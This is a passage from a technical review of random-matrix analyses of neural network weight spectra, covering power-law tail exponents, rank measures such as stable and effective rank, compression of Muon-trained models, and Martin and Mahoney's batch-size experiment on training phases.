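AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet image-classification competition, has three dense layers, whose weight matrices measure 9216 by 4096, 4096 by 4096 and 4096 by 1000. Martin and Mahoney fitted power-law exponents of 2.29, 2.25 and 3.02 to them. They also tried to fit MP curves, holding Q fixed and adjusting the variance by eye. In the first layer, the best curve covered a good part of the eigenvalues, but the bulk decayed into the tail without a crisp edge. No MP curve fitted the second layer, even when they let Q vary as well.

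InceptionV3, a later image network, was the odd case. Martin and Mahoney examined two of its layers. The one from an auxiliary branch had a spectrum with two distinct humps and α = 5.26, while the final layer's spectrum was slightly two-humped, with α = 4.48. Both values lie outside the range where they trusted the method. They suggest that the network may not have been fully optimised, but they don't test this.

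Their wider survey covered 24 layers from ImageNet networks, excluding square or nearly square matrices, and 82 layers from networks for language tasks such as parsing and reading comprehension. More than 80 per cent of the layers had α between 2 and 4, and nearly all the rest were below 6. Among the image layers they list individually, a plain power law fit best in 22 cases and a truncated power law in 10, all with α below 2.2. No layer was better described by an exponential or a log-normal distribution.

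These networks were standard in their day, but most are now of historical interest. Drawing on a series of studies covering tens of thousands of layers, Martin and Hinrichs put α between 2 and 6 in 80 to 90 per cent of layers of large, well-trained modern networks, and rarely below 2 in the best ones. That is about the same share of layers as in the older networks, but the range is twice as wide, and more than half of it lies above 3.5, where the fit was considered unreliable in the 2018 work. The newer figures are decent evidence that long tails are common in trained networks, but much weaker evidence that the tails are power laws.

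### Tests of the power law

Thamm and colleagues first used a Hill plot. They plotted the local slope of the cumulative distribution on logarithmic axes, measured over a sliding window of 20 eigenvalues. A power law would give a long flat stretch at height α − 1 (or its negative, depending on the sign convention). They saw no such stretch in small fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10 or in AlexNet's second dense layer. In the last layer of VGG19, the magnitude of the slope was about 1 for intermediate eigenvalues and about 2 for the largest, which corresponds to α rising from about 2 to about 3. This change might explain why Martin and Hinrichs found two competing cut-offs in this layer.

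They then ran a goodness-of-fit test. They fitted a power law to the eigenvalues in the standard way, generated 2,500 artificial samples from it, and fitted a power law to each sample. The p-value is the fraction of samples that fitted worse than the real eigenvalues did. They rejected the power law if p was below 0.05 or if a truncated power law fitted significantly better.

| Layer | Fitted α | p-value | Truncated version significantly better? | Power law |
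|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small dense network, second layer | 2.51 | 0.002 | Yes | Rejected |
| MiniAlexNet, second convolutional layer | 2.14 | 0.96 | No | Not rejected |
| AlexNet, first dense layer | 2.29 | 0.0004 | No | Rejected |
| AlexNet, second dense layer | 2.25 | 0.0004 | No | Rejected |
| AlexNet, third dense layer | 3.02 | 0.999 | No | Not rejected |
| VGG19, first dense layer | 2.27 | 0.001 | No | Rejected |
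| VGG19, second dense layer | 2.19 | 0.0007 | No | Rejected |
| VGG19, third dense layer | 2.07 | 0.059 | Yes | Rejected |

Thamm and colleagues' exponents for AlexNet and VGG19 match those in Martin and Mahoney's 2018 survey to two decimal places, but the two groups tested the fits differently. Martin and Mahoney compared five candidate distributions and found that a power law fitted AlexNet's first layer best. Thamm and colleagues tested whether a true power law would plausibly produce that layer's eigenvalues and found it implausible. The two results are compatible because the best-fitting of the five distributions can still fit poorly.

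Martin and Hinrichs suggest, in reply to one group of critics, that a failure to find power laws probably comes from not estimating α and the cut-off jointly. This can't explain the table above, because Thamm and colleagues used the same joint procedure and software.

A better defence is that the test can be too strict. With thousands of eigenvalues, it will reject a power law over a small discrepancy. If 2,000 eigenvalues lie in the tail, chance would rarely produce a gap D above about 0.03. The gap in AlexNet's first layer is 0.053, so the test rejects the power law there, even though the fitted curve is never off by more than about five percentage points. The third layer passes with a gap of 0.019, but it has only 1,000 eigenvalues in total, which makes passing easier. Sample size doesn't explain every rejection, however, because the power law also failed in the small dense network, where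 the layer tested has only 512 eigenvalues.

An error of five percentage points may be fine for a rough description of the spectrum. It matters more for the claim that the layer belongs to the same class as a matrix with heavy-tailed entries, because that claim depends on the far tail, where the exponent changes in the VGG19 plot. Thamm and colleagues consider it unclear whether trained weight matrices belong to any such class.

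### Eigenvalue spacings

Thamm and colleagues also looked at the gaps between neighbouring singular values. In a random matrix, singular values tend to keep their distance from each other. To compare gaps in crowded and sparse parts of the spectrum, they first "unfolded" it, rescaling the values so that the average gap is 1 everywhere. For a large class of random matrices the gap s then closely follows the Wigner surmise:

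P(s) = (πs/2) · exp(−πs²/4)

Under this formula, fewer than 1 per cent of gaps are shorter than 0.1, compared with nearly 10 per cent if the values were scattered independently.

The trained networks matched the formula well, with p-values of at least 0.16 across 22 layers from small networks, AlexNet, VGG16 and VGG19. A second test measured how much the number of unfolded values varies between windows of the same length. For windows that hold ten values on average, the variance would be 10 if the values were scattered independently, while random-matrix theory predicts about 0.9. The trained layers again followed the random-matrix prediction, and their variance grew only logarithmically with window length.

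Thamm and colleagues also compared the entries of each singular vector with the bell curve expected for noise. Most vectors in the dense layers matched it, but those belonging to the largest singular values did not. They conclude that most of the spectrum is random and that the learned information is probably concentrated in the largest singular values and their vectors.

The spacing result is weaker evidence for this than it may seem, because unfolding removes the overall shape of the spectrum, including any heavy tail. If we multiply the columns of a random matrix by a fixed list of very unequal numbers, the spectrum can become strongly skewed, with a long tail that depends entirely on the list. Under fairly general conditions, the gaps within the bulk still follow the Wigner surmise. So random spacings are compatible with a heavy tail, and they don't show that the matrix has no structure.

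Thamm and colleagues concede a related point with their example of the student that copies a random teacher. They argue that random-matrix tests work for image classifiers because the learned part of their weights has low rank, and they leave open whether the tests work for other tasks.

### α as a description

Thamm and colleagues do not object to fitting exponents as such. They call α a "heuristic tool" for characterising spectra, as opposed to a genuine property of the tail. This seems the right way to use it in most cases, and the formula for α shows why it still makes sense when no power law holds. Rearranged, it reads

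1/(α − 1) = the average of ln(λᵢ/λ_min) over the tail

So whatever the distribution, α measures how far, on average, the tail eigenvalues extend above the cut-off on a logarithmic scale. In AlexNet's second dense layer, where α = 2.25, the geometric mean of the tail eigenvalues is 2.2 times the cut-off. In the third layer, where α = 3.02, it is 1.6 times the cut-off.

Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Distributed Specialization*, use the exponent as an index of how heavy the tail is. In the language models GPT-2 and Pythia, they identified the neurons in the last layers that most affect the prediction of rare words and word fragments, and compared the spectra of their weights with those of randomly chosen groups of neurons of the same size. The rare-word neurons developed heavier tails during training. This comparison would still be valid if neither spectrum were a power law, because it needs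 only an index of heaviness.

The descriptive reading of α does not justify converting α into μ, predicting the top eigenvalue of a larger matrix, or calling the network scale-free. Under this reading, α = 2 also has no special status as the point where the mean eigenvalue becomes infinite. Whether α is useful for predicting a network's quality is a separate empirical question.

Comparisons also require computing the index in the same way. Many recent studies use the Hill estimator, which applies the maximum-likelihood formula to the k largest eigenvalues, with k fixed by some rule rather than by searching for a cut-off. Liu and colleagues leave out the "1 +" in that formula, so their threshold of 2 for a heavy tail corresponds to an α of 3 in the convention used here.

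### How the shape of the matrix biases α

Hu, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias*, also point out that the width of the MP bulk depends on Q, so two layers can have different exponents merely because they have different shapes.

If k is half the number of eigenvalues, the Hill estimator gives an α of about 2.1 for a large square random matrix and about 3.5 for one with Q = 4. Neither matrix is trained or heavy-tailed, yet both values fall in the range that Martin and Mahoney found in trained networks. A Hill exponent of 2 or 3 is therefore not evidence of a heavy tail without a comparison to the exponent of a random or shuffled matrix of the same shape.

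The bias matters in practice because some training methods treat a large α as a sign that a layer needs more training. Hu and colleagues discuss the final layer of ResNet-18, an image network. When the network sorts images into 100 classes, this layer's weight matrix is 512 by 100. The elongated shape raises α, so such a method could treat a well-trained layer as a poorly trained one.

As a remedy, Hu and colleagues cut every weight matrix into overlapping blocks of one fixed aspect ratio, usually square, pool the eigenvalues of the blocks, and fit α to the pooled set. For convolutional layers, they average several such fits. They tested this inside TempBalance, a method that sets each layer's learning rate according to its α. TempBalance normally excludes very elongated layers. When Hu and colleagues included those layers, the accuracy of VGG19 on a hundred-class image task fell from 74.2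 to 73.2 per cent with the ordinary exponent. With the block-based exponent, accuracy in their experiments held steady or improved.

They also used the exponents to decide how many weights to delete from each layer of LLaMA-7B, a language model. With 80 per cent of the weights deleted, using the block-based exponent instead of the original method reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, from 96 to 79. Blocks of 2000 by 2000 did best, while blocks of 500 by 500 gave perplexities between 88 and 99, on average only slightly better than the original method.

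These experiments show that the corrected exponent is more useful for two tasks, which is only indirect evidence that it measures the tail more accurately. Dividing the matrix into small blocks removes the bias caused by its shape, but the signal-plus-noise model implies that it also hides some of the structure the exponent is meant to detect. A signal of strength 40 spread evenly over the 1000 by 250 matrix produces a spike at 3.01, 34 per cent above the bulk edge. In a 250 by 250 block, the same signal has strength 20 and produces a spike at 4.2, only 6 per cent above the bulk edge of 4.

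Shape does not explain all the variation in exponents in the 2018 survey either, which used the full search for a cut-off. The most elongated matrices, the first dense layers of the VGG networks, have a Q of about 6 and exponents between 2.04 and 2.32, among the lowest in the survey. The final layers of the larger ResNets have a Q of about 2 and exponents above 3.5.

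## Rank measures for weight matrices

The tail exponent describes only a layer's largest eigenvalues. Rank measures summarise the whole spectrum in a single number, roughly how many directions contribute substantially to the weight matrix. Five are common in this literature, and their values can differ greatly for the same matrix. Multiplying every weight by the same constant changes none of them. For this reason, Martin and Mahoney prefer them to the distance between a layer's weights and their starting values, which grows even when training only rescales the layer.

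### Five definitions

The hard rank is the ordinary rank of a matrix, the number of singular values above zero. Because computers round numbers, in practice it is the number of singular values above a tiny cut-off. *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* (Ipsen and Saibaba, 2024) gives the default cut-off in the programming language Matlab as the longer dimension of the matrix times the gap between the largest singular value and the next larger number the computer can represent. For the random 1000 by 250 matrix, the cut-off is about 7 × 10⁻¹², while the smallest singular value is around 16. The hard rank therefore drops only when the matrix maps some direction to zero, and the slightest change to the entries can raise the rank again.

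The stable rank compares the total with the strongest direction:

R_s = (λ₁ + … + λ_M) / λ_max

The sum in the numerator is the squared Frobenius norm of W (the sum of its squared entries) divided by N. The stable rank is 1 if only one eigenvalue is nonzero and M if all the eigenvalues are equal. It never exceeds the hard rank.

Matrix entropy measures how evenly the eigenvalues share the total. Let pᵢ be the share of λᵢ, that is, λᵢ divided by the sum, and let R be the hard rank. Then

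S = −(Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ) / ln R

which is 1 for equal shares and close to 0 when one eigenvalue has nearly everything. The effective rank drops the scaling and takes the exponential:

R_eff = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The effective rank, R_eff, is the number of equal eigenvalues that would have the same entropy as the actual eigenvalues. It equals the hard rank R raised to the power of the entropy S, so entropy and effective rank contain the same information on different scales. With a hard rank of 500, a fall in entropy from 0.92 to 0.91 lowers the effective rank by 6 per cent.

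Martin and Mahoney added the MP soft rank, which measures how far the largest eigenvalue stands out from the random bulk:

R_mp = λ⁺ / λ_max

It is the only one of the five that requires fitting an MP curve. The others come straight from the eigenvalues.

### A weak signal in a random matrix

Adding a signal of strength 40 to the random 1000 by 250 matrix gives the following values:

| Measure | Random matrix | With the signal |
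|---|---|---|
| Hard rank | 250 | 250 |
| Stable rank | 111 | 84 |
| MP soft rank | 1 | 0.75 |
| Matrix entropy | 0.9774 | 0.9768 |
| Effective rank | 220.6 | 219.9 |

The signal accounts for only 0.6 per cent of the squared Frobenius norm, so the sum of the eigenvalues rises only from 250 to 251.6. But the largest eigenvalue rises from 2.25 to 3.01, and the stable rank and the MP soft rank both divide by it, so both fall by a quarter. Entropy depends on all 250 shares, and only one of them has changed much.

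The stable rank and the soft rank fall together because the stable rank is a constant multiple of the soft rank (here about 111) when the matrix's shape is fixed and its spikes account for little of the eigenvalue sum. The soft rank then adds no information beyond the stable rank. The two may no longer be proportional if the spikes account for a large share of the sum or the MP curve fits badly.

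A random matrix (left-hand column) falls below the maximum on most of these scales. Its stable rank is about M/(1 + 1/√Q)², which is 44 per cent of M for this shape and 25 per cent for a square matrix. Its unscaled entropy is about ln M − 1/(2Q). Dividing by ln M gives 0.92 for a square matrix with 512 columns, whereas Martin and Mahoney write that a random matrix has entropy 1. A value below the maximum therefore cannot be read as a sign of learning without comparing it with the value for a random matrix of the same shape.

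This affects one of the newer uses of stable rank. In *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density*, Preen and Smith (2026) looked for a measure that takes little compute and indicates vulnerability to membership inference, an attack that tries to tell whether a given record was in the training data. The strongest attacks take a lot of compute because the attacker has to train many comparison models (64 in this case). The rank correlation between stable rank and overall attack success was 0.87 across 44 fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 0.60 across another 44 trained on a dataset of numerical records. The correlations were lower, at 0.67 and 0.54, for the gap between training and test accuracy, which is the usual low-compute indicator.

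But the hidden layers were 512 to 4,096 neurons wide, and over that range the stable rank of a random square matrix grows from 128 to 1,024. Preen and Smith think stable rank is mainly a stand-in for network size here. One way to test this would be to divide each layer's stable rank by that of a shuffled copy. The correlation also did not hold for attacks limited to one false alarm in a thousand, where it was 0.02 on CIFAR-10 and −0.44 on the other dataset.

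### The three-layer network of 2018

Martin and Mahoney first tried these measures on a small network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons, trained on CIFAR-10 for up to 100 epochs. The network is now mostly of historical interest, but it shows the same pattern as the calculation above. In the last 512 by 512 layer, the stable rank roughly halved during training, while the entropy fell only from about 0.92 to just below 0.91.

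Training raised the largest eigenvalue from about 3.2 to about 7.2 but barely changed the sum of the eigenvalues. The stable rank, which is the sum divided by the largest eigenvalue, therefore fell by a factor of 2.25, from around 128 to around 57. The entropy was 0.92 before training, as the MP law predicts for a random matrix of this size, so only the later drop of 0.01 reflects training. That drop corresponds to a fall in effective rank from about 311 to about 290.

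The bulk kept roughly its original width, so the old edge of 3.2 still applies and the soft rank is about 0.44. The edge is harder to place in the auxiliary layer of InceptionV3, whose spectrum has two humps. Martin and Mahoney considered an edge at about 5, which gave a terrible fit, and one at about 10, which matched the outline of the bulk but overestimated its variance. The largest eigenvalue is near 30, so the soft rank is 0.17 with the first edge and 0.33 with the second. Where they find no acceptable fit, they set λ⁺ to zero, which makes the soft rank exactly 0. The soft rank of a layer like this one therefore depends a good deal on the analyst, and a drop to zero may reflect a decision to stop fitting rather than a sudden change in the weights.

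### When one eigenvalue dominates

If a matrix has 100 equal eigenvalues, raising one of them tenfold lowers the stable rank from 100 to 109/10 = 10.9. The effective rank falls only to about 88 and the entropy only from 1 to 0.97, while the hard rank stays at 100.

*A preference for local interaction between layers emerges during training* (2026) describes stable rank as "roughly the number of patterns among which the weight is spread". This fits many spectra but not this one, in which 99 patterns of equal strength still hold 91 per cent of the total. The stable rank is low only because it divides the total by the largest eigenvalue. Effective rank is closer to what most people would mean by the number of directions in use, but for the same reason it is poor at detecting the one that grew.

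Ipsen and Saibaba use a matrix of this kind to show that stable rank does not behave much like a dimension. If the large singular value belongs to a single column, deleting that column raises the stable rank from 10.9 to 99, whereas deleting a column can never raise the ordinary rank.

The measures can even move in opposite directions. Suppose a layer starts with 50 eigenvalues of 1 and 50 of 0.1, and training turns these into one eigenvalue of 4 and 99 of 1. The stable rank falls from 55 to 26, while the effective rank rises from 68 to 98. In Martin and Mahoney's MiniAlexNet, stable rank and entropy both fell, but stable rank fell proportionally more in the first dense layer and entropy in the second.

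### What "the rank fell" can mean

Two papers that report a fall in rank may use different formulas. Ipsen and Saibaba note that mathematicians also call the stable rank "effective rank" or "numerical rank". The entropy-based effective rank is also computed in different ways. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) computes the shares from squared singular values, as above, while *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026) uses the singular values themselves. Without the squaring, large values count for less, and the effective rank in the tenfold example is about 99 instead of 88.

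The two papers may also be measuring different things. The optimiser Muon turns each gradient into an update whose singular values are all equal, or nearly so. *Musec* (2026) accordingly finds that these updates have almost full effective rank, but *NuMuon* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) reports "pronounced low-rank structure" in the weights they produce. Both findings can hold because successive updates can reinforce one another in some directions and cancel in others.

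The baseline can also differ between papers. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* compares Muon with Adam, the more usual optimiser, and reports that Muon's attention weights have a higher stable rank and entropy. *NuMuon* compares the stable rank with its largest possible value. The two papers don't conflict, because *NuMuon* also reports a somewhat higher stable rank for Muon than for AdamW, a version of Adam, in the layers it plots. On *NuMuon*'s scale a random square matrix would score 0.25, so only a score well below that suggests that training has concentrated the weights.

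### Low stable rank, compression and lost directions

Engineers care about rank partly because they can use it to shrink a model. They replace an N by M matrix with the product of an N by k matrix and a k by M matrix, which takes k(N + M) numbers to store instead of NM. For the 1000 by 250 matrix, this saves space only if k is below 200. The best choice keeps the k directions with the largest eigenvalues, and the loss is the sum of the discarded eigenvalues divided by the sum of all of them.

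Martin and Mahoney say that stable rank indicates how many directions a relatively good approximation needs. By that reading, the tenfold example needs 11, but its 11 strongest directions hold only 18 per cent of the total, and reaching 90 per cent takes 90 of them. In a matrix from Ipsen and Saibaba, each singular value is half the one before. Its stable rank is at most 4/3, and three directions hold 98 per cent of the total, however large the matrix. A low stable rank can occur in either case, because it reflects how large the top eigenvalue is relative to the total, not how quickly the others decrease.

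Dolatabadi and colleagues tested compression directly. Their optimiser, NuMuon, limits each update to a certain number of directions, and it left every weight matrix with a lower stable rank than Muon did. They then compressed language models of 1.8 billion parameters by 40 per cent with three published methods. The table gives the perplexity, where lower is better:

| Compression method | AdamW | Muon | NuMuon |
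|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 15.4 | 17.6 |
| ASVD | 719 | 1,444 | 20.6 |
| SVD-LLM | 27.9 | 26.4 | 19.2 |
| Dobi-SVD | 28.8 | 20.4 | 18.6 |

NuMuon's model was worse than Muon's before compression but better after it, with every compression method used. This is good evidence that limiting the updates makes a model easier to compress, but weaker evidence that stable rank is the reason, since the limit could also affect the rest of the spectrum. The compression method also matters a lot. In the Muon column, the same weights, with the same stable rank, end up at 20.4 with one method and 1,444 with another.

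Low-rank updates can make a model easier to compress, but they can also raise its perplexity before compression. In a smaller model, restricting every update to 5 per cent of the maximum rank gave a perplexity of 29.1, which rose to 31.9 after 80 per cent compression. With Muon, the same compression raised perplexity from 19.2 to 50.3.

A matrix can have a low stable rank or be easy to compress and still have full hard rank, meaning rank in the strict sense. Most trained layers do have full hard rank. In Martin and Mahoney's survey of pre-trained networks, 6 of the 24 image layers had a smallest singular value close to zero, and these layers had lost up to 15 per cent of their eigenvalues. None of the 82 language layers had lost any. The affected image layers still had heavy-tailed spectra, so their rank loss was much milder than the rank collapse that forms the extra phase in Martin and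 Mahoney's scheme.

### The rank of weights and the rank of activations

Activations are the numbers a layer outputs for a particular input. Collecting them for many inputs, one column per input, gives an activation matrix. The same measures apply to this matrix, except the MP soft rank, which would need its own random baseline. The rank of an activation matrix depends on the inputs and the function f as well as the weights.

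If all the singular values of W are equal, W has the highest possible stable rank, and discarding any singular direction loses as much as discarding any other. But if all the inputs a lie in a ten-dimensional subspace, the products Wa span at most ten dimensions, and a matrix of rank ten can replace W without changing any of them. Many compression methods therefore use data as well as weights. *Lillama* (2024), for instance, reports that activations in transformers, the networks behind current language models, have lower rank than the weights, and so it fits its small matrices to a layer's outputs.

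Low-rank weights don't guarantee low-rank activations, because the activation function f can raise the rank. In a 2018 experiment, *Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations* forced the inputs to f to have rank 100. The outputs had full rank, and their 100 strongest directions explained only 94 per cent of the variance.

Full rank here means hard rank. The stable rank of activations is often tiny, even before training. *When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?* (Davis and Drusvyatskiy, 2025) proves that for a layer with random Gaussian weights, it stays below a constant that is independent of the width. With ReLU, this happens because every output is zero or positive, so the activation vectors all have a component in the same all-positive direction. In a wide layer without biases, that direction accounts for at least 1/π (about 32 per cent) of the activations' total squared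 size, so the stable rank can't be much above 3.1. The random 1000 by 250 matrix has a stable rank of 111, but after ReLU its outputs would have a stable rank of about 3 or less. A low stable rank in the activations is therefore little evidence that the weights have learned anything.

Whether rank rises or falls over many layers seems to depend on the measure and the network. *Understanding Transformers for Time Series* (2025) describes a "flow-of-ranks" in which non-linear functions and the mixing of layers gradually raise the numerical rank. In *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks*, Hadfield (2026) applies a different measure to two language models and finds that the dimension falls from layer to layer. For multiplication by a weight matrix alone, Hadfield proves a bound that links the rank of the data to the rank of the weights, assuming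 large matrices in general position with power-law spectra. If the data and the weights each have half the maximum dimension, the dimension of their product is between a quarter and a half of the maximum.

Davis and Drusvyatskiy use the stable rank of activations to predict when an optimiser like Muon should help. Let G be the gradient for a layer, with singular values σᵢ, and let A be the activation matrix coming into that layer. An update with equal singular values guarantees a larger fall in the loss than an ordinary gradient step when

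(Σ σᵢ)² / Σ σᵢ² ≥ R_s(A)

They call the left-hand side the nuclear rank of the gradient. If it is 30 and the activations have a stable rank of 3, the guaranteed fall is ten times as large. The guarantee covers one step at a time and is only a lower limit on the improvement, so it doesn't show which optimiser does better over a whole run. When they trained a small GPT-style model, the stable rank of the activations stayed low and the nuclear rank of the gradients stayed large.

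Sonthalia and colleagues found that gradients have only one or two large directions, but such gradients can still have a high nuclear rank. For example, a gradient with one singular value of 10 and 400 of 0.5 has a stable rank of 2 and a nuclear rank of about 220. The 400 small values make up half of the sum of squares and almost all of the plain sum.

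## The five-plus-one phases and the batch-size experiment

Martin and Mahoney's main evidence for the "5+1 phases of training" comes from finished networks. They trained one small network many times with different batch sizes and compared the spectra at the end. The experiment supports treating the phases as classes of finished spectra much better than as stages that a network passes through as it trains, although the name suggests stages.

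### Six shapes

The five main phases differ in how well an MP curve fits the ESD and in what lies above the curve's edge.

| Phase | Test on the ESD | Signal Δ in the noise-plus-signal model |
|---|---|---|
| Random-like | An MP curve fits all of it, and the largest eigenvalue lies at the edge | Zero or small |
| Bleeding-out | An MP curve fits all but a few eigenvalues just above the edge | Medium |
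| Bulk+spikes | An MP curve fits all but one or more eigenvalues well above the edge | Larger, with low rank |
| Bulk-decay | An MP curve fits poorly, and a heavy tail starts at the edge, with some spikes | Complex, and only partly concentrated in spikes |
| Heavy-tailed | A random matrix with heavy-tailed entries is a better description than any MP curve | Large and strongly correlated, with little noise left |
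| Rank collapse | A large share of the eigenvalues are zero | Not modelled |

LeNet5 is their example of bulk+spikes in a trained network, and AlexNet is their example of a heavy-tailed one.

### Where one phase ends and the next begins

A spectrum passes from the random-like phase to the bleeding-out phase when more eigenvalues lie just above the edge than chance would put there. Martin and Mahoney describe the excess as a "shelf" whose distance from the edge is of order M^(−2/3). For the random 1000 by 250 matrix that is 0.025, so the shelf might run from 2.25 to about 2.3, though the scaling doesn't fix its exact width. This boundary has the strongest theoretical support of the phase boundaries because it corresponds to the BBP transition, but it is hard to locate in a single matrix, since a spike that has only just emerged moves by about 0.03 from run to run. Martin and Mahoney suggest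 either estimating the noise variance very precisely or training the network many times and pooling the eigenvalues. In the pooled histogram, a real spike near the edge appears as a small bell-shaped bump.

Bleeding-out differs from bulk+spikes only in how far eigenvalues lie above the bulk, and the definitions give no cutoff between "just above" and "well above". A signal of strength 28 gives the example matrix an eigenvalue of 2.35, and one of strength 32 gives 2.52. Most people would probably call 2.35 bleeding-out and 2.52 a spike. In MiniAlexNet's first dense layer, Martin and Mahoney leave open whether nine of the 18 eigenvalues outside the bulk are spikes or only bleeding out.

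What separates bulk+spikes from bulk-decay is the curvature of the density around the edge. An MP density falls to zero like √(λ⁺ − λ), so its graph is concave there and drops ever more steeply. A power-law density is convex and flattens out as it falls. In bulk-decay, the histogram flattens into a tail instead of dropping to zero, the bulk itself fits worse, and the spikes lie farther out. (A short version of the work, Martin and Mahoney (2019), in *Traditional and Heavy-Tailed Self Regularization in Neural Network Models*, has the words "concave" and "convex" the wrong way round.)

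The random 1000 by 250 matrix should have only about nine eigenvalues between 2.0 and 2.25, which is too few to show clearly which way the curve bends. Pooling ten runs helps, but if the spikes land in slightly different places in each run, the pooled histogram may show a smooth tail even though every run has a clean bulk and separate spikes.

Bulk-decay gives way to the heavy-tailed phase when the analyst gives up on the MP curve. In bulk-decay the best curve already misses a large part of the eigenvalues, and in the heavy-tailed phase a reasonable fit is, in Martin and Mahoney's words, "very difficult if not impossible". InceptionV3 shows how uncertain this call can be. Their summary of the phases lists the network as heavy-tailed, while a footnote gives its final layer as an example of bulk-decay. (Another footnote says that nearly all production-quality models are in the bulk+spikes phase.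 From the context, this must mean heavy-tailed.)

### Zero eigenvalues and the shape of the matrix

Rank collapse should be the easiest phase to recognise, since one only has to count zero eigenvalues. But Martin and Mahoney mistakenly write in the 2018 paper that, under the MP law, a mass of eigenvalues at zero appears when Q > 1, and they repeat this in the 2021 journal version.

The condition should be Q < 1, meaning that the matrix has more columns than rows. WᵀW has M eigenvalues, but its rank cannot exceed N, the number of rows of W. If M is larger than N, at least M − N of the eigenvalues, a share of 1 − Q, must be zero. For a 250 by 1000 matrix, Q is 0.25 and at least 750 of the 1,000 eigenvalues of WᵀW are zero, whatever the entries of W are. The transposed matrix has Q = 4, and if its entries are random with variance one, the smallest eigenvalue is about 0.25. When Martin and Mahoney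 check pre-trained layers for lost rank elsewhere in the 2018 paper, they correctly say that the smallest singular value should be above zero for Q > 1.

The correction affects what rank collapse means. Because N is at least M by convention, the shape of a matrix never forces an eigenvalue to be zero, so a mass of zeros in a trained layer must come from the weights. The smallest eigenvalue of a random square matrix is of order 1/M², or about 0.00002 for M = 250, so it could be wrongly counted as zero if the numerical cut-off is too loose.

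Martin and Mahoney produced rank collapse in MiniAlexNet by adding an extreme penalty on the size of the weights. They count this phase separately from the other five because they regard it as a sign of over-regularisation, in which a network is too constrained to learn well.

### The batch-size experiment

MiniAlexNet has two convolutional layers followed by three dense ones. Martin and Mahoney analysed the first two dense layers, which measure 4096 by 384 (Q ≈ 10.7) and 384 by 192 (Q = 2). They trained the network on CIFAR-10 with a learning rate of 0.01, the factor that multiplies the gradient to give a step. The momentum was 0.9, so each step also carried over 90 per cent of the previous one. They trained for at most 100 epochs (passes through the training images), stopping sooner if the training loss met a stopping rule. They left out the usual explicit regularisers, such as a penalty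 on large weights.

They then varied only the batch size, using 500, 250, 100, 50, 32, 16, 8, 4 and 2. For each size they trained ten networks from different random starting weights and pooled the final eigenvalues of each layer. The first dense layer went through all five main phases:

| Batch size | Final spectrum of the first dense layer |
|---|---|
| 250 and above | Random-like |
| 100 | Bleeding-out |
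| 32 | Bulk+spikes |
| Below 32 | Bulk-decay |
| 2 | Heavy-tailed |

The change from bulk+spikes to bulk-decay has no exact batch size. Where Martin and Mahoney discuss a batch size of 16 by itself, they still call the layer bulk+spikes. They base the heavy-tailed label at a batch size of 2 on the histogram's appearance. Its main body stretches out until it almost touches the spikes, and its curvature changes, which they describe as "consistent with" the heavy-tailed phase. The second dense layer changed similarly but showed only four of the five phases.

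Test accuracy, the share of unseen images that the network classifies correctly, rose as the batch size fell, but the trend at the smallest sizes is less clear. Martin and Mahoney write that test accuracy "actually increases for extremely small b" and that it gradually declines with larger batches. This could mean that accuracy was highest at a batch size of 2, or that it rose from there to a peak at a slightly larger size. In the second case, the heavy-tailed networks were not the most accurate.

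Training accuracy was roughly flat up to a batch size of about 100 and fell beyond that. The random-like networks had therefore also fitted their training images less well, so their lower test accuracy may partly reflect incomplete training.

### Four claims about the phases

The experiment supports four easily conflated claims to very different degrees: that the shapes are distinct, that the soft rank orders them, that a training run passes through them in that order, and that later phases mean better regularisation.

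The spectra at batch sizes of 500 and 2 are clearly distinct, but neighbouring phases blend into each other. Martin and Mahoney write that the spectra vary "continuously" with batch size. Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025), in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*, also describe a "smooth transition", and they fit the whole range with a single family of random matrices. Unlike the change from ice to water, most of these transitions have no known sharp threshold. The only exception is the emergence of the first spike, and its threshold is strictly sharp only for infinitely large matrices.

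In the batch-size experiment, the soft rank ordered the phases. Both the soft rank and the stable rank fell steadily as batch size decreased, in both layers. But part of this ordering is true by definition, because the soft rank is 1 when the MP curve fits the whole spectrum, and Martin and Mahoney set it to 0 when no curve fits.

Ranking different matrices by soft rank can give the wrong phase order. Adding a signal of strength 150 to the random 1000 by 250 matrix gives a largest eigenvalue of 23.8 and a soft rank of only 0.09, although the spectrum is a perfect bulk with one spike. Similarly, LeNet5, the standard case of bulk+spikes, has a soft rank of about 0.14. With either choice of edge, this is lower than the value for InceptionV3's auxiliary layer, which has no clean bulk, so LeNet5 would be in the later phase by soft rank alone.

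The batch-size experiment compares the end points of separate runs, so it doesn't test whether a single training run passes through the phases in order. Martin and Mahoney also followed training over time at a batch size of 16. The first dense layer began random-like, reached bulk+spikes within a few epochs and stayed there, while its largest eigenvalue drifted from about 3 to about 4. The second dense layer also changed little after the first few epochs. They draw the full sequence of phases as a curve of soft rank falling over time, but they call it a "typical (hypothetical) run".

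Part of the order follows from continuity. If the largest eigenvalue starts at the edge and ends far above it, it must pass through the positions between, so a run that ends in bulk+spikes has been through bleeding-out, unless one very large step skipped it. There is no similar argument that a bulk with spikes must later decay into a heavy tail. In the journal version, Martin and Mahoney add that the spectra of different layers settle at different rates, and that some move back and forth as they do. A network as a whole therefore need not be in any one phase.

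They say that the taxonomy can be used to compare different architectures, or networks with different amounts of regularisation, as well as to describe the order of events in training.

**Later phases mean better regularisation.** Regularisation usually means anything that helps a network do better on unseen data, often by limiting how closely it can fit the training data. Martin and Mahoney treat a falling soft rank as a sign of "self-regularisation". Defining regularisation as a falling soft rank would make the claim true automatically, so testing it requires an independent measure such as test accuracy.

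Accuracy in the experiment rose as the phases advanced, though this is uncertain at the smallest batch sizes. Explicit regularisers pushed the spectra in the same direction. Adding dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, moved the spikes to much larger eigenvalues, and both stable rank and entropy fell further than without it. A moderate penalty on the size of the weights had a similar effect. This is decent evidence that regularisation affects the spectrum, but weaker evidence that a network with a later-phase spectrum is better regularised, because other influences can produce the same shapes.

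### What else changes with the batch size

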